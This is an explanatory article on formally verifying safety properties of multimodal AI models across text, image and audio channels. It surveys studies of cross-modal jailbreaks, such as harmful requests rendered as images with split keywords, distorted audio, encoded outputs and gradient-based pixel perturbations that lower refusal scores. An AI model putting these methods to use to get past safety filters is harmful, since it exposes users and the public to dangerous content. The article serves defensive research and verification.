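# Formal verification of safety across the text, image and audio inputs of one AI model

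## How text and images enter one model, and why its safety can differ between them

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input. Most take text and images and answer in text, and some take audio as well. Each kind of input is called a channel or modality. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, and usually test this by sending harmful requests and counting refusals.

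Engineers developed formal verification for software and computer chips. They state precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so on every input in a stated set. For a multimodal model, they would have to prove a safety property, which is a precise statement of what the model must never output, across every input channel. This is difficult because a model may refuse a request in typed text but answer it when the same words appear in a picture, and some models do the opposite.

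### From words and pixels to vectors

A typical vision-language model has a language model at its core. Language models compute on lists of numbers, called vectors, so every input must first be converted into vectors. For text, a program called a tokenizer splits the sentence into word pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors are called embeddings, and a sentence of ten tokens becomes ten of them. Typed text can only produce embeddings that are already in the table.

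Images have no vocabulary, so they need more processing steps than text. An image encoder, itself a neural network, cuts the picture into square patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 24 patches along each side, or 576 in total. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. These vectors don't yet fit the language model, so a small network called a projector converts each one into a vector of the same length as a word embedding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, write this process as e = P(E(x)), where x is the image, E the encoder, P the projector and e the resulting vectors. The model then joins the image and text vectors into one sequence and runs it through the same layers.

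The number of vectors per image varies by model. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, encodes a blank 512-by-512-pixel image as 256 vectors and a blank 1,536-by-1,536-pixel image as 2,304, or one vector per 32-by-32-pixel square.

Audio enters the same way, through its own encoder and projector. The encoder usually starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and outputs a vector for each short stretch of sound. The language model therefore receives one long sequence of vectors. The text vectors are rows of a finite table, while the image and audio vectors can lie anywhere between and around those rows and shift slightly whenever a pixel or sound sample changes slightly.

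### Why a refusal learned on text may not carry over

Builders often start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests, attach an encoder and a projector, and train the combination on images with text. The model learned its refusals on token embeddings, so image vectors with the same meaning may or may not trigger them, depending on chance and any later safety training. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from vision-language models, attributes the usual name for this problem, "mismatched generalization", to Wei and colleagues. The term means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model may be able to read text in a picture when its safety training covered only typed text.

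Two studies from 2026 looked for the mechanism inside the network. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched ten open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters for individual neurons that cause refusals. The study replaced each candidate neuron's activity on a harmful request with its average activity on harmless ones, then measured how much less likely the model became to begin its answer with a refusal. With text requests, it found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, and disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images and a neutral question found zero to nine. In a separate analysis, about five directions in the model's internal space were enough to capture text safety, while visual safety needed at least fifty.

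Their behavioural results fit this. When the text asked only for the steps of the activity shown in the image, refusal rates across the ten models ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful pictures and from 61% to 100% for pictures containing the harmful words. Most refusals of pictures of text seem to happen because the model reads the words.

Wang and colleagues compared refusal directions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, images, audio and video. A refusal direction is the model's average internal vector on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. The directions from image-only, audio-only and video-only requests were nearly parallel to the text direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means parallel). For requests spread over two input types, the similarity fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the vector was 45% to 72% as long as the text vector. The shorter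 length explained most of the weaker signal, accounting for 88.3% of the variance in their decomposition.

One paper finds visual refusal scattered and the other finds it lined up with text, most likely because they used different images. Wang and colleagues used typographic images (pictures whose content is written text), whereas 86% of the harmful pictures in the neuron search were real photographs. If so, the image channel carries at least two kinds of input for safety purposes, and good behaviour on pictures of text is weak evidence of good behaviour on photographs.

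### The measured gap

Researchers measure the gap by giving a model the same request in several forms and comparing either how often it refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A judge, usually another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or not.

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested 1,900 prompts on four vision-language models and three audio models. It reported that models with near-perfect safety on text (0% attack success) failed in over 75% of cases after simple changes to the form of the prompts. The highest attack success rate was 89%, for Llama 4 models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the request rendered as an image and its key words broken up. On the same subject, plain text-to-speech audio succeeded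 25% of the time against GPT-4o's audio model and 19% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Distorting the sound raised the rate to 74% for GPT-4o's audio model and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Those figures need some care. *Beyond Text* was a workshop paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and its general statements go further than its results support. It claims over 70% success on weapons requests across all models, yet GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V peaked at 17 to 24% on images. On ordinary harmful requests, the best image attack on Llama 4 reached 40.8%. The 0% for GPT-4o on text and the 74% on audio come from different models, because the audio tests ran on a separate audio version. The results are still serious, because for some models and subjects, text scores were excellent while image scores were terrible.

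Later studies checked more carefully whether the two forms of a request mean the same thing. *MMAligner* (2026) used two language models to compare 972 pairs, and both classified at least 97% as having the same intent. Refusals of unsafe inputs still fell by an average of 31.61% across four open models when the input included an image. Two older models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the multimodal versions.

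*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) started from image-text pairs and used Gemini to fuse each pair into a single sentence as a text-only control. Twelve of thirteen models were less safe with the image than with the sentence. Differences ranged from 13.8 points worse with the image (Ovis2.5-9B) to 4.7 points better (MiniCPM-4.5), and the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B was a negligible 0.2 points. Some of this difference may reflect understanding more than safety, because the fused sentence puts into words what the picture only shows. But all thirteen models also handled harmless requests with alarming surface features worse when an image was present, refusing more of them. The twelve that were less safe with images were therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply more lenient.

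Wang and colleagues tested the widest range of input forms, turning 520 harmful requests into eleven variants across text, image, audio and video. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90% of the requests that arrived through a single channel, even when that channel was image or audio, but only about 75% of those that combined channels. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about 50% of the combined requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop purely to the interaction of channels, which seems too strong, because the combined variants also split the request into two parts that the model has to put back together. A request in two parts might be harder to recognise even if both were text.

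Some evidence points the other way altogether. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, a study from the data company Appen, had 26 experienced testers write 363 pairs of adversarial prompts, each pair using one strategy with an image and without. Seventeen people rated the answers. Text came out slightly weaker overall, and for GPT-4o by a wide margin:

| Model | Attack success, text only | Attack success, text and image |
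|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |
| All four | 35% | 31% |

Different success rates for text alone probably explain much of the difference from the other studies. If a model refuses nearly every plain text request, changing the form of the request can only make the model less safe. Here, skilled testers using role-plays and similar text prompts already got past the defences about a third of the time, which left far less room for images to increase the success rate.

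The difference in safety between text and images can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) sent the same prompts as text and as black-on-white images in seven languages. Switching from text to images raised attack success on GPT-4.1-mini from 2% to 21% in Slovenian, but only from 1% to 5% in English. On Llama 4 Scout in English, it lowered attack success from 11% to 4%. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) covered ten languages with 100,440 image-text pairs. They found that, on average, harm carried by the image was the greater danger in widely used languages, while harm carried by the text was the greater danger in the others. However, the image-harm and text-harm groups contain different requests, so the result doesn't show what happens when one request changes form.

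Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a prompt. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to every prompt in a set without changing the text. On harmless questions about sensitive topics, refusals rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On harmful requests, the blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points. Longer input did not cause the rise in refusals, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. Blank images raised its refusals from 54% to between 73% and 86%, but adding the same number of tokens as neutral text never raised them above 54%. Several open models showed no effect, and in two the effect was reversed.

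Audio can have the opposite effect. *RedVox* (2026), a benchmark of speech models, found that adding silent or noisy audio to a harmful text request made open models give harmful answers more often, by up to 20% for Voxtral.

The studies show that a model's safety score on one type of input is a poor guide to its safety on the others. Whether images or text are less safe, and by how much, depends on the model, the language and the kind of request, so a safety guarantee has to be established for a particular model and account for differences in both directions.

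### Harm that exists only in the combination

In an interaction-only failure, the text and the image are each harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and so is a remark about wondering what falling feels like, but together they suggest that someone is at risk.

For *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people rate the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Of the 27 possible patterns of ratings, 17 occurred across 8,187 pairs. Models then rated the pairs. Their accuracy was about 90% when the image, text and pair were all unsafe, but fell to between 20% and 55% when only the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly. Asking models to reason through the image, the text and then the combination helped the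 weaker ones by up to nine points, but the best score stayed at 65.3, against 91.0 for humans (on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

This experiment measured classification, and a model that misjudges a pair might still refuse it, while one that judges it correctly might still comply. CSR-Bench comes closer to measuring behaviour. Its safety part contains 1,087 pairs whose text and image each carry little risk alone, and the sixteen models handled between 36% and 70% of them acceptably. Neither benchmark shows how often such pairs occur in ordinary use, because the designers chose the proportions. For verification, though, it matters only that such pairs exist. Proofs that the model is safe on all text alone and on all images alone would cover none of them.

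### Testing and proving

All the results above come from tests, in which researchers chose inputs, ran them and counted the outcomes. A test result describes the inputs tried and, with good sampling, supports an estimate for similar ones. The near-perfect text scores in Kumar and colleagues' study may well have been accurate, but they did not apply to the image prompts. More testing reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because an attacker can choose an input that no tester thought of.

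A proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee, for one input or a set of inputs, that the property holds within stated limits. For example, suppose a toy model's only input is a number x between 0 and 1, the brightness of a one-pixel image. The model computes the score 3x − 1 and refuses whenever the score is above zero. At x = 0.6 the score is 0.8. Changing x by at most 0.2 changes the score by at most 0.6, so the score can't drop below 0.2, and the model refuses at every brightness from 0.4 to 0.8. This calculation is a certificate for infinitely many images, but it doesn't cover brightnesses outside that range. At x = 0.3 the score is −0.1 and the model answers, which doesn't contradict the certificate.

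A verifier is a program that produces certificates. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Suppose a verifier tests only the two ends of the range, x = 0 and x = 1, and declares the property proved if the model refuses at both. A toy model with the score |x − 0.5| − 0.1 scores 0.4 at each end, so this verifier reports a proof. But at x = 0.5 the score is −0.1 and the model answers, so the verifier is unsound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

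A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property as true or false. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and a third toy model shows how that happens. Its network makes two copies of the input, a = x and b = x, and computes the score a − b + 0.5. The copies cancel, so the score is always 0.5 and the model always refuses. A fast verifier that tracks the range of each number separately doesn't record that a and b are equal. It records only that each is between 0 and 1, so it puts the score between −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes negative numbers, so the verifier returns "unknown" for a property that is true.

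A verifier can prove this case by splitting the range of x into three equal pieces and checking each one separately. Within each piece, a and b differ by at most a third, so the score is at least 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, which is enough for the proof. A complete verifier keeps splitting cases in this way until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. This can take a long time, because the number of cases can grow very quickly as inputs and neurons are added. An incomplete verifier stops earlier, and a result of "unknown" is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

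## Stating the property to be proved

Before a verifier can check that "the model is safe on every channel", the claim has to be written as a formula that specifies which inputs count, what makes an answer harmful and how the channels must relate to each other. Different specifications give different properties, and a proof of one may do little to establish another.

We write M(t, i) for the model's answer to a text t and an image i, and ∅ for an empty channel. A judge H returns 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so the verdict on an input is V(t, i) = H(M(t, i)). Audio would add a third argument. For now, we assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, as it does when it picks the most probable token at every step.

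### Four candidate properties

- Channel safety: V(x) = 0 for every x in X_m. No input in the set X_m of channel m leads to a harmful answer.
- Consistency: V(t, ∅) = V(∅, i) whenever R(t, i). If a text and an image mean the same, which is what R(t, i) stands for, the verdicts on them agree.
- Joint safety: V(t, i) = 0 for every t in X_text and every i in X_image. No combination of text and image leads to a harmful answer.
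- Bounded gap: |p(t, ∅) − p(∅, i)| ≤ δ whenever R(t, i). Here p is the probability of a harmful answer, and the two channels may differ by at most δ.

The specification has to define the input sets. X_text might contain every sequence of up to 1,000 tokens, and X_image every image of 336 by 336 pixels. An image alone rarely tells a model what to do, so evaluators usually add a fixed neutral text such as "Describe this image", and ∅ then stands for that text. The specification should include any such placeholder, because even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request.

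Channel safety and joint safety concern single runs, so one bad input refutes them. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint form and counts a failure whenever an image-text pair leads to an output in a harmful set. Consistency and the bounded gap compare two runs, which makes them relational properties, also called hyperproperties. A harmful answer to an image doesn't refute consistency on its own, because the model must also be run on the matching text. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines an ordinary property as a set of inputs with a set of allowed outputs. A hyperproperty replaces the single inputs with tuples of inputs, and what it allows can depend on all the inputs and outputs together.

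Deployed models usually sample their answers at random. At each step the model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, all above zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every sequence up to the length limit has some chance of appearing. If the judge flags even one of those sequences as harmful, the probability of harm can't be zero unless the developer excludes unlikely tokens from sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker claim that this probability is rarely exactly zero. For a model that samples, "no harmful answer" therefore has to become p(x) ≤ α for some small α, where p(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to input x.

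The sampling settings belong in the property too. On one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. (Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.)

A guarantee can also average over prompts. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a system that answers safely with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. But averaging can hide differences between channels. Suppose a model complies with request A only as text and with request B only as an image. Over the two requests, the harm rate is 50% in both channels, so the average gap is zero even though the channels disagree on every request. The formula above avoids this by requiring the bound to hold for each pair.

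### How the properties relate

Joint safety is the strongest of the four properties for a model that doesn't sample. If the input sets include ∅, joint safety contains channel safety as a special case. It also implies consistency, because verdicts that are all 0 agree. Neither channel safety nor consistency implies joint safety.

A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly consistent and completely unsafe. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms across text, image, audio and video and tested eleven models on them. Unified-IO2 came close to this extreme, with the highest consistency score, 0.83, and the lowest safety score, 0.30. The consistency score is exp(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores, so 0.83 corresponds to a spread of about 0.04 around a low average. Because each of the 24 scores is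 an average over requests, the consistency score can't show whether the same requests fail in every form.

The safety of each channel alone does not imply joint safety, because some failures occur only when channels are combined, as with the rooftop photograph and the remark about falling. Joint safety still doesn't follow if we also require consistent verdicts on matching inputs across channels. For example, a toy model might read one bit from the text and one from the image, treat an empty channel as 0, and give a harmful answer only when both bits are 1. Each channel alone is safe, and matching text and image inputs get the same verdict, safe, but the pair (1, 1) produces harm.

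Consistency is useful mainly for extending a proof from one input channel to another. Suppose V(t, ∅) = 0 for every text t in X_text. Consistency then gives V(∅, i) = 0 for every image i that has a counterpart in X_text. It guarantees nothing for images without a counterpart, which may include most photographs.

When safety is stated as a probability, the same step gives a weaker bound for images than for text. If every text has harm probability at most α and the gap is at most δ, an image with a counterpart has harm probability at most α + δ. For α = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.011, eleven times the bound for text. To be useful, δ has to be about as small as α, so a gap of one percentage point is too large in this example.

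Turning probabilities back into verdicts also loses information. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a verifier for language models, classifies a prompt as safe if the probability of an acceptable answer is at least τ, and as risky otherwise. With τ = 0.99, harm probabilities of 0.0099 for the text and 0.0101 for the image give opposite verdicts, although they differ by only 0.0002. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.90 are both classified as risky, although they differ by 0.88. Agreement between verdicts therefore does not imply a bounded gap between probabilities, or vice versa.

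A model that refuses everything satisfies all four, so a specification must also require usefulness, for example by listing harmless requests that the model must answer.

### When a text and an image mean the same

Consistency depends mostly on the relation R, and nobody has defined R for natural images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) come close to a definition in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They introduce a converter K that turns an input d from one channel into another while preserving all the information needed for a task, and they call a model consistent if its answer to K(d) always equals its answer to d. They assume that K exists and leave finding it to others. For their experiments, they chose tasks such as solving equations, where a screenshot preserves all the needed information.

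For pictures of things, the usual substitute is a judgment by a model or a person. Pan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o check whether each generated picture matched the harmful phrase behind it. The two models disagreed on 7.6% of images and 11.3% of videos, and 96 cases still needed human reviewers after two rounds of generation. Missing objects were the most common fault. This procedure is reasonable for a benchmark, where people can settle the difficult cases one by one, but a proof requires R to be settled for every image in the set.

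Another substitute, saying that R holds when the model's internal vectors for the text and the image are similar enough, would be close to circular. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity of a model's vectors for matching inputs correlates with how consistently it answers them. If a model represented text and images very differently, few pairs would be above the threshold, so there would be little to prove. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) adds that comparing whole representations doesn't separate the components that carry the answer from the rest.

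R can be defined exactly for pictures of text. Let r(t, f, s, a) be a program that draws text t in font f at size s, with its top left corner at pixel a. Then R(t, i) holds exactly when i = r(t, f, s, a) for some permitted font, size and position. van Sprang and colleagues built their benchmark this way. They drew questions of up to 800 characters in black DejaVu Sans on white, at 200 dots per inch. A harder version has ten images of each question, one for each combination of three fonts and three resolutions, and one in colour.

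Suppose the canvas is 336 by 336 pixels and a short request fills a block 200 pixels wide and 20 high. The block fits in 137 horizontal and 317 vertical positions, so one font and one size give 43,429 images, and a computer could run the model on all of them. But 95 printable characters can form about 10^1,582 texts of up to 800 characters, so a proof for all of them has to handle many inputs at once. At nine combinations of font and size, these texts yield fewer than 10^1,589 images, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^815,642 possible colour images on this canvas.

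The permitted settings need to be chosen carefully, because different texts can produce the same image. In some fonts a capital I and a small l look identical. Both spellings must then get the same verdict, because each must match the verdict on the shared image. That is harmless, and arguably good. But if the settings allow white letters on a white background, every text can produce the same blank image, so consistency forces one verdict on all texts. Boetius and Leue describe a similar collapse, in which requiring any two nearby inputs to get the same class forces a network to give one class everywhere.

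R therefore needs a condition that the text is legible. Pan and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on their typographic images and required an exact match. At first 97.8% of the images passed, and all passed after corrections. van Sprang and colleagues instead asked the tested model to transcribe each image and left out questions it misread. Excluding misread questions makes sense for measuring reasoning, but it is a poor choice for a safety property because a model can misread a few letters and still understand a harmful request well enough to answer it.

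Requiring an exact rendering also excludes the same picture after it has been compressed or photographed from a screen. Adding a tolerance, so that R also holds for images within a distance ε of a rendering, fixes part of this. If ε is too large, the ambiguity returns, because a 3 and an 8 differ by only a few dark pixels.

Even with a precise R, the consistency property may be false, in which case no verifier can prove it. Among the 15 models that van Sprang and colleagues tested, the best gave the same answer to text, image and mixed versions of a question 90.7% of the time, counting only questions it had transcribed correctly. Resolution and colour affected the results, but font did not. Agreement on safety verdicts should be easier to achieve than agreement on answers, because two different answers can both be harmless.

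### The judge as part of the property

"Harmful" needs a definition, just as R does. Nazeri and colleagues start from a set of harmful answers, concede that nobody can list it, and replace it with a judge that they treat as a black box. The judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation fixes some decidable judge, and the guarantee holds relative to that judge. If the judge H only searches for the word "ransomware", a model could be certified even though it writes working ransomware and calls it a backup tool.

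Unlike an image classifier, which outputs a label, a language model outputs a sequence. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^518 possible answers of 100 tokens, and the property must specify whether each one is harmful. Nazeri and colleagues simplify this by assuming that every continuation of a harmful beginning is also harmful, which lets a search stop early. This assumption suits a list of banned words better than a judge that considers meaning, because an answer that quotes a scam letter and then explains how to recognise it may look harmful halfway through and fine at the end. BEAVER applies its judge only to complete answers, so it can use any deterministic judge.

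BEAVER's judge evaluates only the answer, which is not enough to determine joint safety. "Yes, that amount is fine" can be harmless or deadly depending on what the user asked and what the picture shows. The verdict must therefore be a function H(t, i, y) of the text t, the image i and the answer y. This requires a judge that can interpret images, and it may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

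One shortcut is to look only at how the answer begins. Yeon and colleagues built their attack detector on the probabilities of the first output token, which they say strongly reflect whether the model will refuse. A property such as "the first token is a refusal token" is much easier to verify because it resembles a classifier's label, but it is a weaker guarantee, since a model can apologise and then comply.

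Refusal and harmlessness are different properties. Pan and colleagues recorded refusal and harm as separate flags, each decided by a majority vote of five language models, and sent 3–2 splits to people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro understood a harmful request sent through two channels, it gave a harmful answer 9% of the time and refused 56% of the time, so at least a third of its answers were neither harmful nor refusals. Because a model could be consistent in what it refuses but inconsistent in what harm it does, the specification has to state which flag it uses.

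Boetius and Leue's formalism uses one auxiliary network to generate the inputs to compare and another to test whether the outputs satisfy the property. The rendering program fits the first role and the judge fits the second. Both networks must express the intended sets exactly. A renderer can do this, but a trained judge can't because it only approximates harm, although statistical corrections exist for known error rates.

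In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of each forbidden answer by ε, for every prompt. Because the bound doesn't depend on the prompt, the idea is attractive for a model with several input channels. The forbidden set is again impossible to list, so they use a finite sample. Their example is a service that receives ten requests per second and may give at most one forbidden answer a year, for which they suggest ε ≈ 10⁻⁹. That is about right if the set contains only one answer. With a thousand answers, the bounds add up to 10⁻⁶ per request, which allows about 300 forbidden answers a year.

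### Whether a judge of meaning can be complete

A better judge may not close the gap between "flagged" and "harmful". Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably sort a model's outputs by meaning. They contrast semantic rules, such as "no instructions for illegal acts", with syntactic ones, such as "no word from this list".

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues base part of their argument on Rice's theorem, a classical result on the limits of computation. It shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. Whether code written by a model acts as malware is such a question. *Position* (2024), the later conference version of their paper, repeats the first version's admission that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because their memory and outputs are bounded. The theorem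 explains why malware detection is hard but doesn't prove anything about a particular model.

Their other argument does hold for bounded outputs. A user can ask the model to answer in a code, meaning any reversible rewriting of strings. A harmful answer is just as harmful in code to a user who can decode it, so a filter based on meaning should block both forms. Suppose the filter allows "hello" but blocks a certain recipe. Some code swaps the recipe with "hello". The user may know that code, so "hello" could be the recipe in disguise, and the filter must block it. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed string, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

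The proof is valid, but it sets a very demanding standard for the filter. A code that turns one particular recipe into "hello" has to contain the recipe, so a user who can write down the code already knows the recipe. Someone who doesn't know it needs a general code, such as shifting every letter by three places. The output of such a code looks like gibberish, and a cautious filter could block any text it can't read. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually have to rely on general codes. The threat is still more than theoretical, because they also report that GPT-4-turbo gave unsafe answers in encrypted form that other models didn't recognise as harmful.

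Blocking gibberish is not a complete defence either. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that take a set amount of computation to open. Assuming such puzzles exist, they prove that for every language model there is a second model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. They also prove that some models have no prompt filter that is both reliable and much faster than the model itself, though they grant that the models in this proof may behave in contrived ways.

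These results still allow a proof relative to a fixed judge H. H divides a finite set of outputs into two groups, so "the model never produces an output that H flags" is a well-defined formula. The results do rule out a general guarantee that H flags everything harmful. A verifier also has advantages over the filters in these theorems. It can use the model's weights, it can run for much longer than the model, and its judge can read the prompt that asked for the code. With several channels, the judge has to read all of them, because an attacker could put the letter table in the image and the question in the text.

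Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can split a harmful task into harmless requests and make them in separate conversations. I think a better judge can't solve this problem at all. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that encrypt files, send messages and so on, each of which has ordinary uses. All four properties concern one conversation at a time, so a model could satisfy every one of them and still supply all the parts.

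One proposal is to restrict a model to a list of pre-approved outputs. People can check each reply in advance, so the proof only has to show that the model never produces an output outside the list. This could work well for a clinic's booking assistant with forty standard replies, but it rules out a general assistant.

### Whether the channels should behave identically

Consistency rests on the reasonable assumption that inputs with the same meaning deserve the same verdict, but an image rarely means exactly what a text does. A caption might read "a man holding a knife", while the photograph shows him chopping onions. A strict R would exclude this pair because the photograph shows a safety-relevant fact that the caption omits. Almost every natural photograph contains such facts, so a strict R would cover few photographs. A loose R would cover more, but it would require the same verdict for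 some pairs that should get different ones.

Speech has the same problem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, emotion in a voice may be lost when speech is converted to text. A caller who says "I'm fine" while crying may need a different answer from someone who types it, but a model required to treat the recording exactly like its transcript would have to ignore the crying.

Words in an image may also have been written by someone other than the user. A user who uploads a screenshot of a threatening message probably wants help dealing with it, but one who types the same message into an empty chat may want help improving it. A model should handle these cases differently, even though the text is the same.

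A one-sided property avoids some of these difficulties. It states that if R(t, i) holds and V(t, ∅) = 0, then V(∅, i) = 0, so the image must be at least as safe as the text. This is enough to extend a proof about text to the corresponding images, and it lets a developer be stricter with images where that seems wise. It also permits the excessive refusals that several models already show when an image is present, so the usefulness clause has to cover images too. When a known program draws a request on a blank canvas, the image adds no facts to the words, so there is no good reason for a model to comply with it if it would refuse the typed version.

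## What makes image inputs hard to cover

Images are harder to verify than text, and a common explanation is that text is finite while images are infinite. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes images as vectors in a continuous space where every point is a valid image, and sentences as a discrete set. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) contrasts finite vocabularies with the "infinite variability" of what people see.

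This contrast is wrong for a model that receives an image file. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 in total, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. That gives the roughly 10^815,642 possible images mentioned earlier. A text of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 10^10,214 possibilities, which is fewer only because the text is short. The two counts are equal at about 160,000 tokens, and some models accept longer texts.

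Nobody can enumerate all possible texts or all possible images. A computer that had run a model a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have tried every text of five tokens but not every text of six, and every setting of three pixels but not of four. A proof therefore depends more on how the inputs are arranged than on how many there are.

Verifiers usually allow each pixel value to be any real number between 0 and 1, which is partly why images are thought of as continuous. This is sound because the range includes every value a pixel can actually take. But it can cause false alarms when a counterexample uses other values. For example, a verifier may report one with a pixel value of 0.5, which no 8-bit image contains because it lies between the adjacent values 127/255 and 128/255.

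### Small steps

Changing a pixel by one level out of 255 usually changes the model's scores only slightly. Text has no such small steps, since no token lies between "knife" and "spoon".

Small steps help attackers who have the model's weights, because they can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which a score changes with each input value. Suppose that moving any one pixel value across its full range would change the refusal score by 0.001. Moving one value by one level then changes the score by about 0.000004. If the attacker moves all 338,688 values by one level, each in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 1.3 and the picture looks the same. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.002. Attackers can use gradients on text too, but only to guess which token to swap, and they must then test the guess.

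Small steps also help the verifier because, if it can bound how fast the score changes, one calculation covers all nearby images, as with the one-pixel model earlier. This helps less with text. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a heuristic analysis of the embedding layer, in which only a small fraction of token swaps have a negligible effect. Other swaps move the input further than the certified radius in embedding space.

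The number of pixel values becomes a problem when a verifier splits cases. Splitting one input's range into three pieces was enough to prove the toy model with two cancelling copies safe. Halving the range of every pixel value in an image just once gives 2^338,688 boxes, or about 10^101,955, and each box contains 128^338,688 images. Practical verifiers therefore compute bounds for a whole box and split only a few values or neurons.

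### Vectors that no word has

At each position in a text, the model receives one of 128,000 rows of the token table. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 colour values and therefore about 10^1,416 settings, and the vectors that come out of the projector are usually far from any row. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average length of these vectors, meaning their distance from zero, in four open models:

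| Model | Patch vectors | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 |

Two LLaVA-1.5 token embeddings of average length are at most 2.2 apart, but a patch vector of average length is at least 38.9 from either. The patch vectors vary a lot, so some are much closer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found a similar gap on 5,000 image-text pairs, with patch vectors usually 10 to 100 times as long as the token embeddings, and up to about 1,000 times.

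Comparing lengths alone may exaggerate the difference between image vectors and text embeddings, because these models rescale each vector before every main computation. But their directions also differ. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the projected image vectors were nearly at right angles to the space of text embeddings. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked up the token embeddings closest in direction to each patch vector, across all layers of 15 models. According to a GPT-5 judge, these tokens described the patch or its picture in only 32% of cases.

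The share rose to 68% when Krojer and colleagues compared the patch vectors with vectors from the model's own layers for words in sentences. Even patch vectors that had just entered the language model were usually closest to word vectors from its middle layers, where a word's vector already reflects its sentence. In one example where the image contained text, the closest matches were exactly the words in the image. Patch vectors therefore seem to resemble partly processed text more than raw word pieces.

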